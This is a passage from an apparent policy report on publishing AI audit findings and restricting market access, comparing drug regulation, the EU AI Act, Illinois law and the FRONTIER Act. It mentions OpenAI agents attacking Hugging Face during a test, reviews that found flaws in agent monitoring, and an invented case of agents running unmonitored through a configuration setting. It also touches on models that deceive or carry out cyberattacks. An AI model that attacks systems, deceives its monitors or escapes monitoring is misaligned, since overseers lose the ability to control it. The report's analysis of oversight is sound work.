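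The Commission would almost certainly announce a large fine against a famous AI company. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask a company to identify the secrets in a decision, which suggests that the drafters expected some disclosure. The lack of a duty to publish matters more in cases that attract less attention. If the Commission evaluated a model and found a serious fault that the developer then repaired, it could close the matter without publishing anything. The public would not learn of a clean result either, so it could not tell a model that passed from one that nobody had examined.

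A journalist could use the EU's general law on access to documents to request the evaluation. That law lets the Commission refuse if releasing the document would harm a company's commercial interests or undermine an inspection, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission would probably rely on those exceptions often.

The EU has a better procedure than Illinois for deciding what counts as a secret, though it covers only material obtained for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. It works like this:

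1. The Commission asks the company to mark the passages it considers confidential.
2. It can set a deadline for the company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version, and describe every redaction in terms that reveal nothing confidential.
3. If the company doesn't respond properly, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
4. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, or thinks there is an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the company and allows a week for objections.
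5. If the company objects, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, on a date at least a week after notifying the company.

The company can explain why a passage is sensitive, since the Commission may not realize that it is, but the company does not make the final decision. The procedure exists mainly so that a company accused of breaking the law can see the evidence. The Commission could use the same steps to prepare a public report on every model it evaluates.

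### Published audits of large platforms

Under the DSA, too, a compulsory audit can be made public while the regulator still sees the full version. Very large platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain which parts of the company it could not audit. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a report that says how it will carry them out and gives reasons for any it rejects.

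Under Article 42, the platform publishes the audit report and its own response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and details that would expose security weaknesses, threaten public security or harm users. But it must then send the complete reports to the Commission and its national regulator, with reasons for the removals. Platforms published the first of these audit reports in November 2024.

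Illinois publishes sooner, but the DSA handles redactions better because platforms know that officials can compare the redacted version with the full one. Under the DSA, readers also see the company's explanation alongside the criticism. Illinois could adopt both practices without making any more secrets public.

| Document | What the public gets | When | Who publishes it | Who controls redactions |
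|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA warning letter | The letter | After the FDA sends it | FDA | FDA |
| FDA Form 483 | Selected forms; others on request | No fixed date | FDA | FDA |
| EU statement of a drug factory's non-compliance | The kind of failure and the authority's response | After the authority's decision | National authority | National authority |
| WHO public inspection report | A summary for compliant sites | After the site is found compliant | WHO | WHO |
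| Illinois AI audit | A summary and a redacted report | Within 30 days of receipt | Developer | Developer; officials also get the redacted copy |
| EU evaluation of an AI model | Nothing guaranteed | No fixed date | Commission, if it chooses | Commission |
| DSA platform audit | The audit report and the platform's response | Within three months of receipt | Platform | Platform; officials get the full reports |

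### The White House's private framework

Governments can also keep the rules of a review secret. On 4 August 2026, Trump administration officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publicly release the new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models, according to Semafor. Some in the industry feared that companies outside the meeting would know too little about the process to volunteer. The officials said they would still hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. Adam Thierer, the critic of AI licensing, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

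There is a sound argument for keeping test questions secret, and some details about the threats under study may be classified. Neither reason justifies withholding what the review covers, who conducts it, or what happens if a model does badly. Without that information, the public would learn very little from an announcement that a model had completed a government review.

### The dispute over editorial control

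In voluntary reviews, a contract usually settles who can publish what. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and were asking for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

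The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, as well as what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other.

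OpenAI's standard practice was to redact confidential information from reports, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text.

OpenAI's answer is better than a demand to approve the whole text, but a company that decides what is confidential may not need that power. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Under such a contract, what the evaluator can publish depends on what counts as confidential. Another person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

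Anthropic's distinction between established and new evaluators is a reasonable security measure, because an inexperienced firm might accidentally reveal something dangerous. It is less suited to earning public trust, because a new firm has no record of publishing unwelcome findings, which gives readers more reason to worry when the company under review can approve the firm's report. Anthropic could protect its secrets just as well with a narrower right to remove dangerous details.

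Approval rights were already in use in October 2025, when METR (2025) published a review of experiments that OpenAI had done before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. The experiments tested whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous. METR disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit the post to OpenAI for review and approval. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own model documentation "where possible and relevant".

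METR has since used a short statement to tell readers how much redactions matter. At the front of the report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These statements reveal none of the companies' secrets and let readers know whether they can rely on the remaining text.

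The Hugging Face report also shows that some redactions remove little information. It quotes an agent that refused to join the attack and called another agent's actions malicious. The report omits the name of the account involved, but readers can still understand what the agent noticed and decided.

METR and Redwood said they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they stood by their findings. A company may not need a damaging fact deleted if it can persuade reviewers to move it from the first page to the thirtieth, and a statement about redactions would not reveal that change.

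In a separate review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency next time.

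The November agreements are an improvement in some ways. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request that confidential information be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

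| Review of OpenAI | What the public can read | OpenAI's control over the text | What reviewers can disclose about it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, experiments on gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | METR's post | Review and approval | METR disclosed the approval requirement | METR |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring system, July–August 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Redaction of sensitive information | Could not independently disclose redactions | CNA |
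| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | The redacted report | Redaction of nonpublic information; feedback on the draft | Whether redactions affected their conclusions | Wijk and colleagues; Reuters |
| Apollo, from November 2026 | Two reports | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely for being unfavorable | How redactions affect conclusions | thezvi |

Apollo still needs OpenAI to confirm what employees tell it, which remains a weak point. OpenAI replied that it has a process for providing such confirmation, according to Boise State Public Radio. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This safeguard is useful, though readers would know only that something was missing. Transluce faces a different limit, because it cannot share results with the public about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders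 know least about.

An opinion piece in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, suggests a fair way to settle these disputes. Companies could correct errors, add evidence and point out security risks, but evaluators would control their own conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The public record would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any important disagreements. The main difficulty is finding another qualified person whom both sides trust, but the reviewer would need to read only the disputed passages.

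### One finding in three versions

The developer, people and systems in this example are invented. An auditor discovers that some of the company's AI agents ran without monitoring, and delivers the report on 30 June 2028. The full version reads:

> From 3 May to 9 June 2028, the monitoring system recorded no actions by agents that staff started on the Juniper cluster with the setting "quiet-trace". Other logs show about 2,300 actions by these agents. Dana Reyes, an engineer, reported the fault on 11 May. Paul Lindqvist, the head of infrastructure, postponed the repair until after a product launch on 6 June. Under its framework, the developer must monitor every agent. We confirmed on 20 June that the repair works on Juniper. The setting still prevents monitoring on the Alder cluster, which the developer will repair by 15 September.

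The regulator needs nearly all of this, but not a written copy of the instructions for avoiding the monitor:

> From 3 May to 9 June 2028, staff could start an agent on the Juniper cluster with a setting that stopped the monitoring system from recording its actions. Other logs show about 2,300 such actions. An engineer reported the fault on 11 May. Paul Lindqvist, the head of infrastructure, postponed the repair until after a product launch on 6 June. The developer's framework requires it to monitor every agent. We confirmed on 20 June that the repair works on Juniper. The same setting still works on the Alder cluster, which the developer will repair by 15 September. [Officials can inspect the two omitted names at the developer's office.]

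The public version has to appear by 30 July, before the second repair:

> For 37 days in May and June 2028, staff could run AI agents without the monitoring system recording their actions. Other logs show about 2,300 such actions. An engineer reported the fault on 11 May, but the head of infrastructure postponed the repair until after a product launch on 6 June. The developer's framework requires it to monitor every agent. We confirmed on 20 June that the first repair works. [One sentence removed for cybersecurity. The developer will publish it by 30 September.]

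The word "first" is important. Without it, removing the last sentence would leave readers thinking that the company had solved the whole problem.

| Detail | Regulator's version | Public version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting | Available on site | Removed | Somebody could use it on the unrepaired cluster |
| Names of the clusters | Included | Removed | They could help an intruder find the weak system |
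| The remaining fault | Included | Delayed until after the repair | Attackers could look for it |
| Engineer's name | Available on site | Removed | Reduces the risk of retaliation |
| Manager's name | Included | Job title only | Readers need to know how senior the decision-maker was |
| Length of the failure and number of actions | Included | Included | Removing them would only spare embarrassment |
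| The warning on 11 May | Included | Included | Removing it would only spare embarrassment |
| The launch as the reason for delay | Included | Included | Removing it would only spare embarrassment |

Another reason to remove the setting's name is that developers train models partly on text from the web, so a published method for avoiding a monitor could end up in the training data of a model the monitor is meant to watch. This risk has no equivalent in a drug factory.

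The company might propose a much shorter public version: "The developer identified and addressed an opportunity to strengthen its monitoring coverage." This would hide the setting, but also the 29 days between the warning and the repair. Disclosing the delay would not help an attacker, and it could show readers that a senior manager had put a launch ahead of the company's own safety rules.

Illinois law does not allow redaction to avoid embarrassment. The developer could still claim that its launch schedule was a trade secret, even though the launch date would be public by then. Officials would receive the same redacted sentence as everyone else, so they might never learn how weak the claim was.

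The decision is harder when a company's most valuable secret might also be the cause of a danger, such as a new training method that makes a model much more capable but also more likely to deceive its users. The public version could include the finding that a change in training had made deception more common, and by how much, without describing the change. Other researchers would then struggle to check the explanation, so the regulator or a second assessor should see the method and confirm the conclusion.

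### When to publish

The public version in the example uses two dates, because most of the finding was safe to publish before the second repair. A rule that releases or withholds an entire report at once forces a worse choice. There are four basic options:

| Timing | Main advantage | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Users can protect themselves | The finding may be wrong, or help an attacker | A present danger that users can avoid |
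| Delayed until a fixed date | The company can reply and make repairs | Users remain uninformed in the meantime | Most serious findings and security details |
| Conditional on the company failing to make repairs | A strong incentive to repair | The public never sees repeated failures that the company fixes | Less serious weaknesses in procedures |
| None | The company may speak more freely | Outsiders cannot check the company or the auditor | Working exploits and personal details |

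Immediate publication is easiest to defend when readers can act on it. If a hospital's AI tool is giving dangerous advice, doctors need to know that day, even if the developer disputes the cause. Few people could use immediate news of a gap in a developer's internal monitoring, and it might help an attacker. The regulator should still hear about the gap at once. In the Tianjin case, the FDA stopped the products without waiting for publication.

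Researchers who find a security flaw in somebody else's software have long given the maker a fixed period, commonly about 90 days, to repair it before they publish the details. The summary of METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring came out within that period, 72 days after the review ended. By then OpenAI had told the reviewers that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. The delay was reasonable, but the publication date should be fixed in advance rather than depend on the company saying it has finished the repairs. Otherwise a company could keep its weaknesses secret for longer by repairing them slowly.

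Conditional publication, in which the regulator publishes a finding only if the company fails to fix the fault, puts more pressure on the company to fix it. US inspectors of financial audit firms use it for some of their criticisms. It works best for isolated faults. A developer that skipped a safety assessment in March, fixed its procedure, and skipped another in October would still have a clean public record. The regulator could prevent that by publishing every year how many faults each company had fixed and how serious they were.

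Keeping reports private can help an auditor get honest answers, particularly when companies take part voluntarily. In the UK's voluntary audits of recruitment tools, privacy was a sensible way to secure cooperation, but it meant that an employer choosing between two of the providers could not tell which one had done badly. The argument for privacy is weaker when an audit is compulsory, because the company has to provide the evidence whether or not it likes the publication rules.

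For a frontier developer, the best default would be to give the regulator the full report on the day the auditor signs it, and to publish the conclusions, grades and developer's reply within 30 days. Details that could help an attacker would be published later, on a set date, unless the developer persuaded the regulator to allow more time. Working exploits could stay private permanently. Illinois already has a 30-day deadline and requires redactions to be explained, so its legislators would mainly need to give officials access to the full report and the power to overrule redactions.

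## Restricting market access after an adverse finding

Publishing a finding does not stop a company from selling the product. To change the company's conduct, a regulator may have to make it expensive to ignore the finding, or keep the product off the market until the company has fixed the fault. The table lists the main measures from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | US drug regulation | EU law on AI models | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
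|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required correction | FDA asks for repairs and can return to check them | Commission can request compliance or risk reduction | Auditor recommends; nothing binding | Verifier recommends; developer must respond |
| Fine | Mostly through the courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
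| Limits on some uses or products | Import alert that exempts named drugs | Commission can request a restriction | None | Emergency order limited to certain users, uses or channels |
| Suspension | Import alert on a whole factory | Urgent interim measures | None for failing an audit | Emergency order for 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Withdrawal or recall | Recall, or seizure through a court | Commission can request either | None | No permanent ban |

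Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products customers already have. The EU AI Act defines both terms for finished AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to "recall" a model. For a model that customers use through the company's own servers, switching off access would probably be enough.

### How drug regulators close a market

An import alert, like the one on the Tianjin company, works quickly because the FDA does not have to prove that any particular shipment is defective. To get off the list, a company has to show that it has corrected the violations and that future shipments will comply. For manufacturing faults, this usually requires another inspection, so a company that fixes its factory in three months may still wait much longer to sell in the United States again.

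Withholding approval is a milder measure, since it blocks new drugs made at the factory but leaves existing ones on sale. It works best on a company with valuable applications pending.

In the EU, a national authority can declare a factory non-compliant and also suspend its manufacturing license. The factory must then pass a new inspection to regain its certificate.

When a company's problems persist, the US government can negotiate a consent decree with it, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce. The company typically hires outside experts to check its repairs, and the FDA decides when the company may resume normal operations. A decree gives the agency detailed control over a company for years but takes a long time to negotiate.

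### Suppliers that patients cannot do without

Blocking a factory's drugs can harm the patients the regulator is trying to protect. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 generic drugs from two Indian factories owned by Ranbaxy. It still allowed in capsules of ganciclovir, an antiviral drug, subject to extra checks, because Ranbaxy was the only US supplier.

Such exceptions became common. ProPublica reported in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or their ingredients from import bans on more than 20 factories, mostly in India. They included more than a dozen drugs from a single Sun Pharma factory that the agency banned in 2022. The FDA said it granted the exemptions to prevent shortages and required additional testing with outside oversight. But it kept the practice largely out of public view, so patients did not know their medicine came from a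 banned factory.

The exemptions may well have saved lives, since a cancer patient can be worse off with no drug than with one from a poorly run factory. However, they weaken the threat of a ban for the manufacturers patients depend on most, because a sole supplier can expect an exemption when a company with ten competitors can lose the whole US market.

A shortage can also follow an inspection even if the regulator imposes no ban. In late 2022, FDA investigators found serious problems with quality records at an Intas factory in India that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. Intas stopped production, and hospitals soon had to ration the drug. The FDA let a Chinese company ship unapproved cisplatin to the US.

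Christopher Stomberg's *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity* (2016), which examined generic drugs other than injections, found evidence that stricter oversight of manufacturing contributed to shortages. He had limited data and had to infer the effect from differences between classes of drugs. Even if he is right, the inspections may have uncovered faults that would eventually have stopped production or hurt patients. In a 2019 report, the FDA examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and linked 62% of the cases to manufacturing or quality problems, which lax inspection would not fix.

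The FDA has sometimes taken a middle course. In 2010 it reached a consent decree with Genzyme, whose factory in Allston, Massachusetts, made medicines for rare genetic diseases. The factory kept operating, but Genzyme paid $175 million and agreed to deadlines for repairs and for moving some of the work elsewhere. If it fell behind on the repairs, the FDA could charge it $15,000 a day for each affected drug. If it was late in moving the work, it could lose 18.5% of its revenue from the affected products. This arrangement kept patients supplied without letting the company profit fully from delay, and it is a better model for an essential AI developer than an open-ended exemption.

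### What the EU can order

The European Commission's *Article 93*, an official online copy of the provision in the AI Act, lists the measures the Commission can request from the provider of a general-purpose model:

- take steps to comply with certain legal duties
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide danger
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

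Oddly, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, but not before it can ask for a recall. The Commission must still judge a recall to be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce an EU-wide risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and declare that no further action is needed. This could settle a case faster than a dispute over a withdrawal. The article does not set a test for lifting a restriction, so the Commission should state in each request what the company must show to return to the market.

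A company can be fined for refusing a request made under these powers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. A request for information or for access to the model restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years. A company therefore cannot escape a fine by prolonging an investigation for a few months.

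Article 5(3) of the same regulation allows faster action. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if three conditions are met:

- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers
- there is a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation
- the Commission adopts a formal decision

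The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This power would be useful if a company planned to release a dangerous model within a week and a full investigation would take months. But the article sets no maximum duration for the measures and does not mention a hearing before they are imposed.

A developer would have grounds to challenge an interim order in court. The AI Act lets the Commission "request" restrictions, while the procedural regulation lets it "order" them, and a lawyer could argue that procedural rules cannot create a stronger power than the act contains. Article 101 also doesn't expressly list disobeying an interim order among the reasons for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying violation. The EU could remove this doubt by writing the power to issue interim orders into the act.

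The Commission has threatened to use its powers to restrict market access but does not appear to have used them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. By early December there was no public record of an Article 93 restriction, an interim order or an Article 101 fine. The known steps were the information requests and the reported plan to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI.

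The EU has instead used legislation to close its market to one kind of AI system. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Such a ban is easier to apply because legislators have already decided that the use is unacceptable. An official restricting a general-purpose model would have to justify restricting a product that also has many legitimate uses.

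### Whether a failed audit stops a company operating in Illinois

In Illinois, an adverse audit does not take away a developer's right to operate. Neither the audit clause in the Senate's version of the law, published by the Illinois General Assembly, nor the penalty provisions in the final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, include that consequence. A company could publish an audit report that lists serious deviations and still release a new model the same day.

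The attorney general can still seek penalties from a large developer for not following its own framework, and the audit report might supply the evidence. But the maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million are not multiplied by the number of days, so a failure lasting a year might cost the developer no more than one lasting a week, unless a court treated the longer failure as several violations.

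New York has the same maximum penalties as Illinois, and California's maximum is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when the governor signed the Illinois law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, acknowledged that its $3 million maximum might be too low but called it a beginning.

The law places one condition on operating a frontier model in the state. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) rightly treats this duty separately from the audit. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not its safety record.

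The penalty for breaking even this condition is weak. A company that doesn't file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, plus any unpaid fees. Illinois could make the condition more useful by refusing to renew a company's filing while the company has an uncorrected critical finding, but the state would first need agreed severity grades for findings and a way for companies to appeal.

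### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Illinois has no such power. An adverse audit alone would fall well short of the federal threshold. A company with poor records might owe penalties, but it could keep selling its models unless those failures were part of a present or impending danger of catastrophe.

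A licensed verifier who found such a danger would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The procedure would then have two main stages:

1. *Provisional order.* The Secretary could act on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the order could come first. It would last no more than 45 days.
2. *Final order.* The Secretary would need a written finding that explained the facts and reasons. This order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

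The company could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The government would have to show that it had adequate evidence. If the company applied on the tenth day, the decision could come as late as day 40, five days before the provisional order expired. The Secretary would need to prepare the final order during the hearing, or the restriction could lapse while the danger remained.

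A final order issued on day 45 would expire on day 135 unless renewed. Each order would state what the company had to do to have it lifted. The company could also apply for early release and get an answer within 14 days. It could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the restriction would stay in force unless the judge decided otherwise.

These safeguards are stronger than those in the EU's rule on interim measures. They would also limit the president. Lori Trahan's office describes the procedure as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could not use that ground to pressure a company informally.

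An order could cover a company's internal use of a model as well as its sales, which matters because a model can cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so removing a product from the market would not have stopped them. By contrast, the EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns its availability on the market. For internal use, the Commission would have to rely on requesting that the company reduce the risk, and the act's research exemptions could hinder such requests.

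### What breaking the rules would cost

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion shows how differently these penalties would work. For simplicity, the example treats one euro as equal to one dollar and spreads sales evenly over the year, so one day's sales are about 55 million.

| Consequence | Cost | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Illinois penalty for a first violation | 1 million | 26 minutes |
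| Highest Illinois penalty for a repeat violation | 3 million | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act: highest penalty for one violation lasting 30 days | 30 million | 13 hours |
| FRONTIER Act: highest civil penalty for disobeying an emergency order for 30 days | 300 million | 5.5 days |
| Highest EU fine, 3% of turnover | 600 million | 11 days |
| Suspension of all sales for 30 days | 1.64 billion | 30 days |

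The developer might have to choose between releasing a new model today and waiting 30 days to finish a safety assessment. If the model would raise sales by 5%, waiting would cost about $82 million. The highest Illinois penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, less than 4% of that amount, so a company that cared only about money would skip the assessment even if it were certain to receive the penalty.

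The EU fine could change that decision only if the company thought a large fine was reasonably likely. A 600 million fine would outweigh the gain if its probability were above about 14%, and a 30-day suspension of all sales would do so above 5%. No regulator has yet fined or suspended a frontier developer under these new powers, so companies can only guess how likely either penalty is.

The figures exaggerate the effect of a suspension in some ways. A company that serves no customers saves some of its computing costs, so it loses less profit than revenue. An EU restriction would also affect only its EU sales. If those were a fifth of the total, each day of suspension would cost about 11 million. But customers who switch to a competitor during a suspension may never return.

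By this calculation, the FRONTIER Act would need more than a daily penalty to enforce an emergency order, because a company that paid 10 million a day to keep making 55 million would still profit. The bill would therefore also let a court order the company to comply, and it would make willful violations a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. An executive may be willing to spend company money to defy an order but is unlikely to risk prison for it.

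Fixed penalties are harsher for smaller companies. For a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is more than two days' sales. A percentage of revenue would treat companies of different sizes more consistently, and a daily charge would give them a reason to finish repairs quickly. Illinois could combine the two and raise the daily charge if a company missed a deadline.

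### Switching off a model that hospitals depend on

The drug exemptions suggest that a regulator would hesitate to suspend a model used by hospitals, banks and public agencies. Suspending a model could also cause harm faster than stopping production of a drug. A hospital may have several weeks' supply of a medicine when a factory closes, but software that relies on a model's API could stop working within minutes. Nurses might be in the middle of a shift when they lose a tool that summarizes patients' records, and a bank might lose its fraud checks.

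Replacing a model should often be easier than replacing a drug. A competitor can offer another model without building a factory, and some customers already use software that lets them switch between models. Others would need weeks of testing, particularly if they use the model to help with medical decisions. Competitors might also lack the computing capacity to serve all the displaced customers at once.

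Another advantage of software is that a developer can usually restore an older version. If an update caused the danger, the regulator could suspend the new version and let hospitals use the previous one. This would not work if the older version had the same fault or the developer had shut it down. Developers should therefore keep a tested earlier version available to essential customers for a few months after each major release.

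The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit a restriction order to certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or to uses without specified safeguards. Article 93 does not list these options, but its power to "restrict" a model's availability seems broad enough to include them.

For example, an invented model starts carrying out cyberattacks when it works as an agent with internet access. Its ordinary text answers still appear safe. A regulator could close access in stages:

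| Time after the order | What stops | What continues | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Agents with internet access; all new accounts | Text answers for existing customers | Developer preserves all logs |
| Day 15, if the fault remains | Text answers for most customers | Text answers for listed hospitals, banks and agencies | Those users start moving to a replacement; outside evaluators check the logs |
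| Day 60, if the fault still remains | All public access | An older version, if tests show it is safe | Developer demonstrates a repair before reopening |

This plan would remove the dangerous function immediately while giving essential users two months to prepare. After a repair, outside evaluators could repeat the test the model failed, and the regulator could restore access in reverse order. The staged restrictions would also give the developer a reason to act before day 15.

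Partial restrictions depend on knowing where the danger lies. They would be inadequate if the model could deceive the systems monitoring it, or if an attacker could misuse a hospital's account. A complete shutdown might then be right, even though some services would suffer. The FRONTIER Act would not require the Secretary to compare the danger with the harm from a shutdown, although the partial options would allow for that comparison. Adding an explicit duty to consider essential users would be useful, provided it did not prevent urgent action.

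A developer has more reason to take the regulator seriously if it knows its customers can manage without its model for a month. Regulators could therefore prepare for a suspension by keeping a list of services that would endanger people if they lost a particular model, and by requiring those services to test a fallback every year. Any exemption from a suspension should be public, have an end date and come with extra monitoring, because the FDA's exemptions show how easily a temporary exception can become a routine way of avoiding a difficult decision.

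### Models that nobody can recall

None of these measures works well on an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A regulator could make the developer take down its own copy and stop offering the model as a service, which would reduce casual use, but it could not find every other copy, and those copies would remain usable indefinitely.

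Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs or weights. This would stop a developer from relaunching the model under a new name after a small change. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would generally not bind an unconnected person who, acting alone, had modified an old copy. Article 93 likewise addresses providers, so it would not reach everyone who had saved a copy of the model.

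For these models, the useful time to restrict access is before the weights are published. The EU's interim power could keep the weights off the market while officials examine strong early evidence of a danger, and a US emergency order could do the same if the risk were catastrophic and imminent. Both powers depend on somebody finding the problem in time, and neither Illinois's yearly audit nor the EU's optional evaluations guarantees a check before release. A developer planning to publish a frontier model's weights should therefore have to complete an outside evaluation first, even if this isn't required for models it can switch off.

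## Whether published findings change conduct and trust

In Illinois, an adverse audit won't stop a developer from selling its models, and the penalties are small for a very large company. The state therefore relies heavily on publicity to make developers behave well.

Publishing audit findings can affect the audited developer, its competitors, and its customers and investors. Suppose a report shows that a developer released a model before finishing its safety tests. The developer might install a check that blocks early releases. Its competitors might review their own procedures to avoid similar headlines. Customers might switch to another model, or investors might sell their shares. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others, since competitors could tighten their procedures even if no customer read the report.

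### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence concerns the effect on companies other than the one named. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, adopted a national policy of issuing press releases about sites with serious violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson found that publicizing one site's violations led other sites to comply better and have fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

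Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from other influences because OSHA used a cutoff. It generally issued a press release if the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of its ten regions. A site fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to make the news. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies had little chance to plan around it.

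OSHA sent the press releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so Johnson looked for changes at nearby sites in the same sector. In Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at sites within five kilometers, a fall of 73%. In earlier research cited in the draft, an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected site by 28% to 48%. Inspections triggered by serious accidents also became less common near the publicized sites. Johnson equated one press release with at least 40 inspections in the draft but with 210 in the published paper, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

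Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their workers would react. In the draft's results, improvement was substantial where unions were strong and absent where they were weak, even though many of the affected workplaces may not have had a union. According to an American Economic Association article, declining unions and struggling local newspapers could weaken the effect, though workers might use social media instead.

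AI developers could face similar pressure. They compete for a small group of specialists, and an engineer who dislikes what an audit reveals can threaten to leave even without a union. But Johnson studied ordinary workplaces, which inspectors rarely visit. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered, so a press release could remind a manager that the agency existed. The few frontier developers already follow regulators closely, and they may learn little about their own chances of getting caught from one more published finding.

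### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example of publishing inspection results for customers. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illnesses fell by 20%, an estimate based on a comparison with the rest of California.

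Later research has cast doubt on that last result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and new figures on illnesses that doctors must report. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. When the outbreak ended, illness fell sharply in Los Angeles, but it also fell in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

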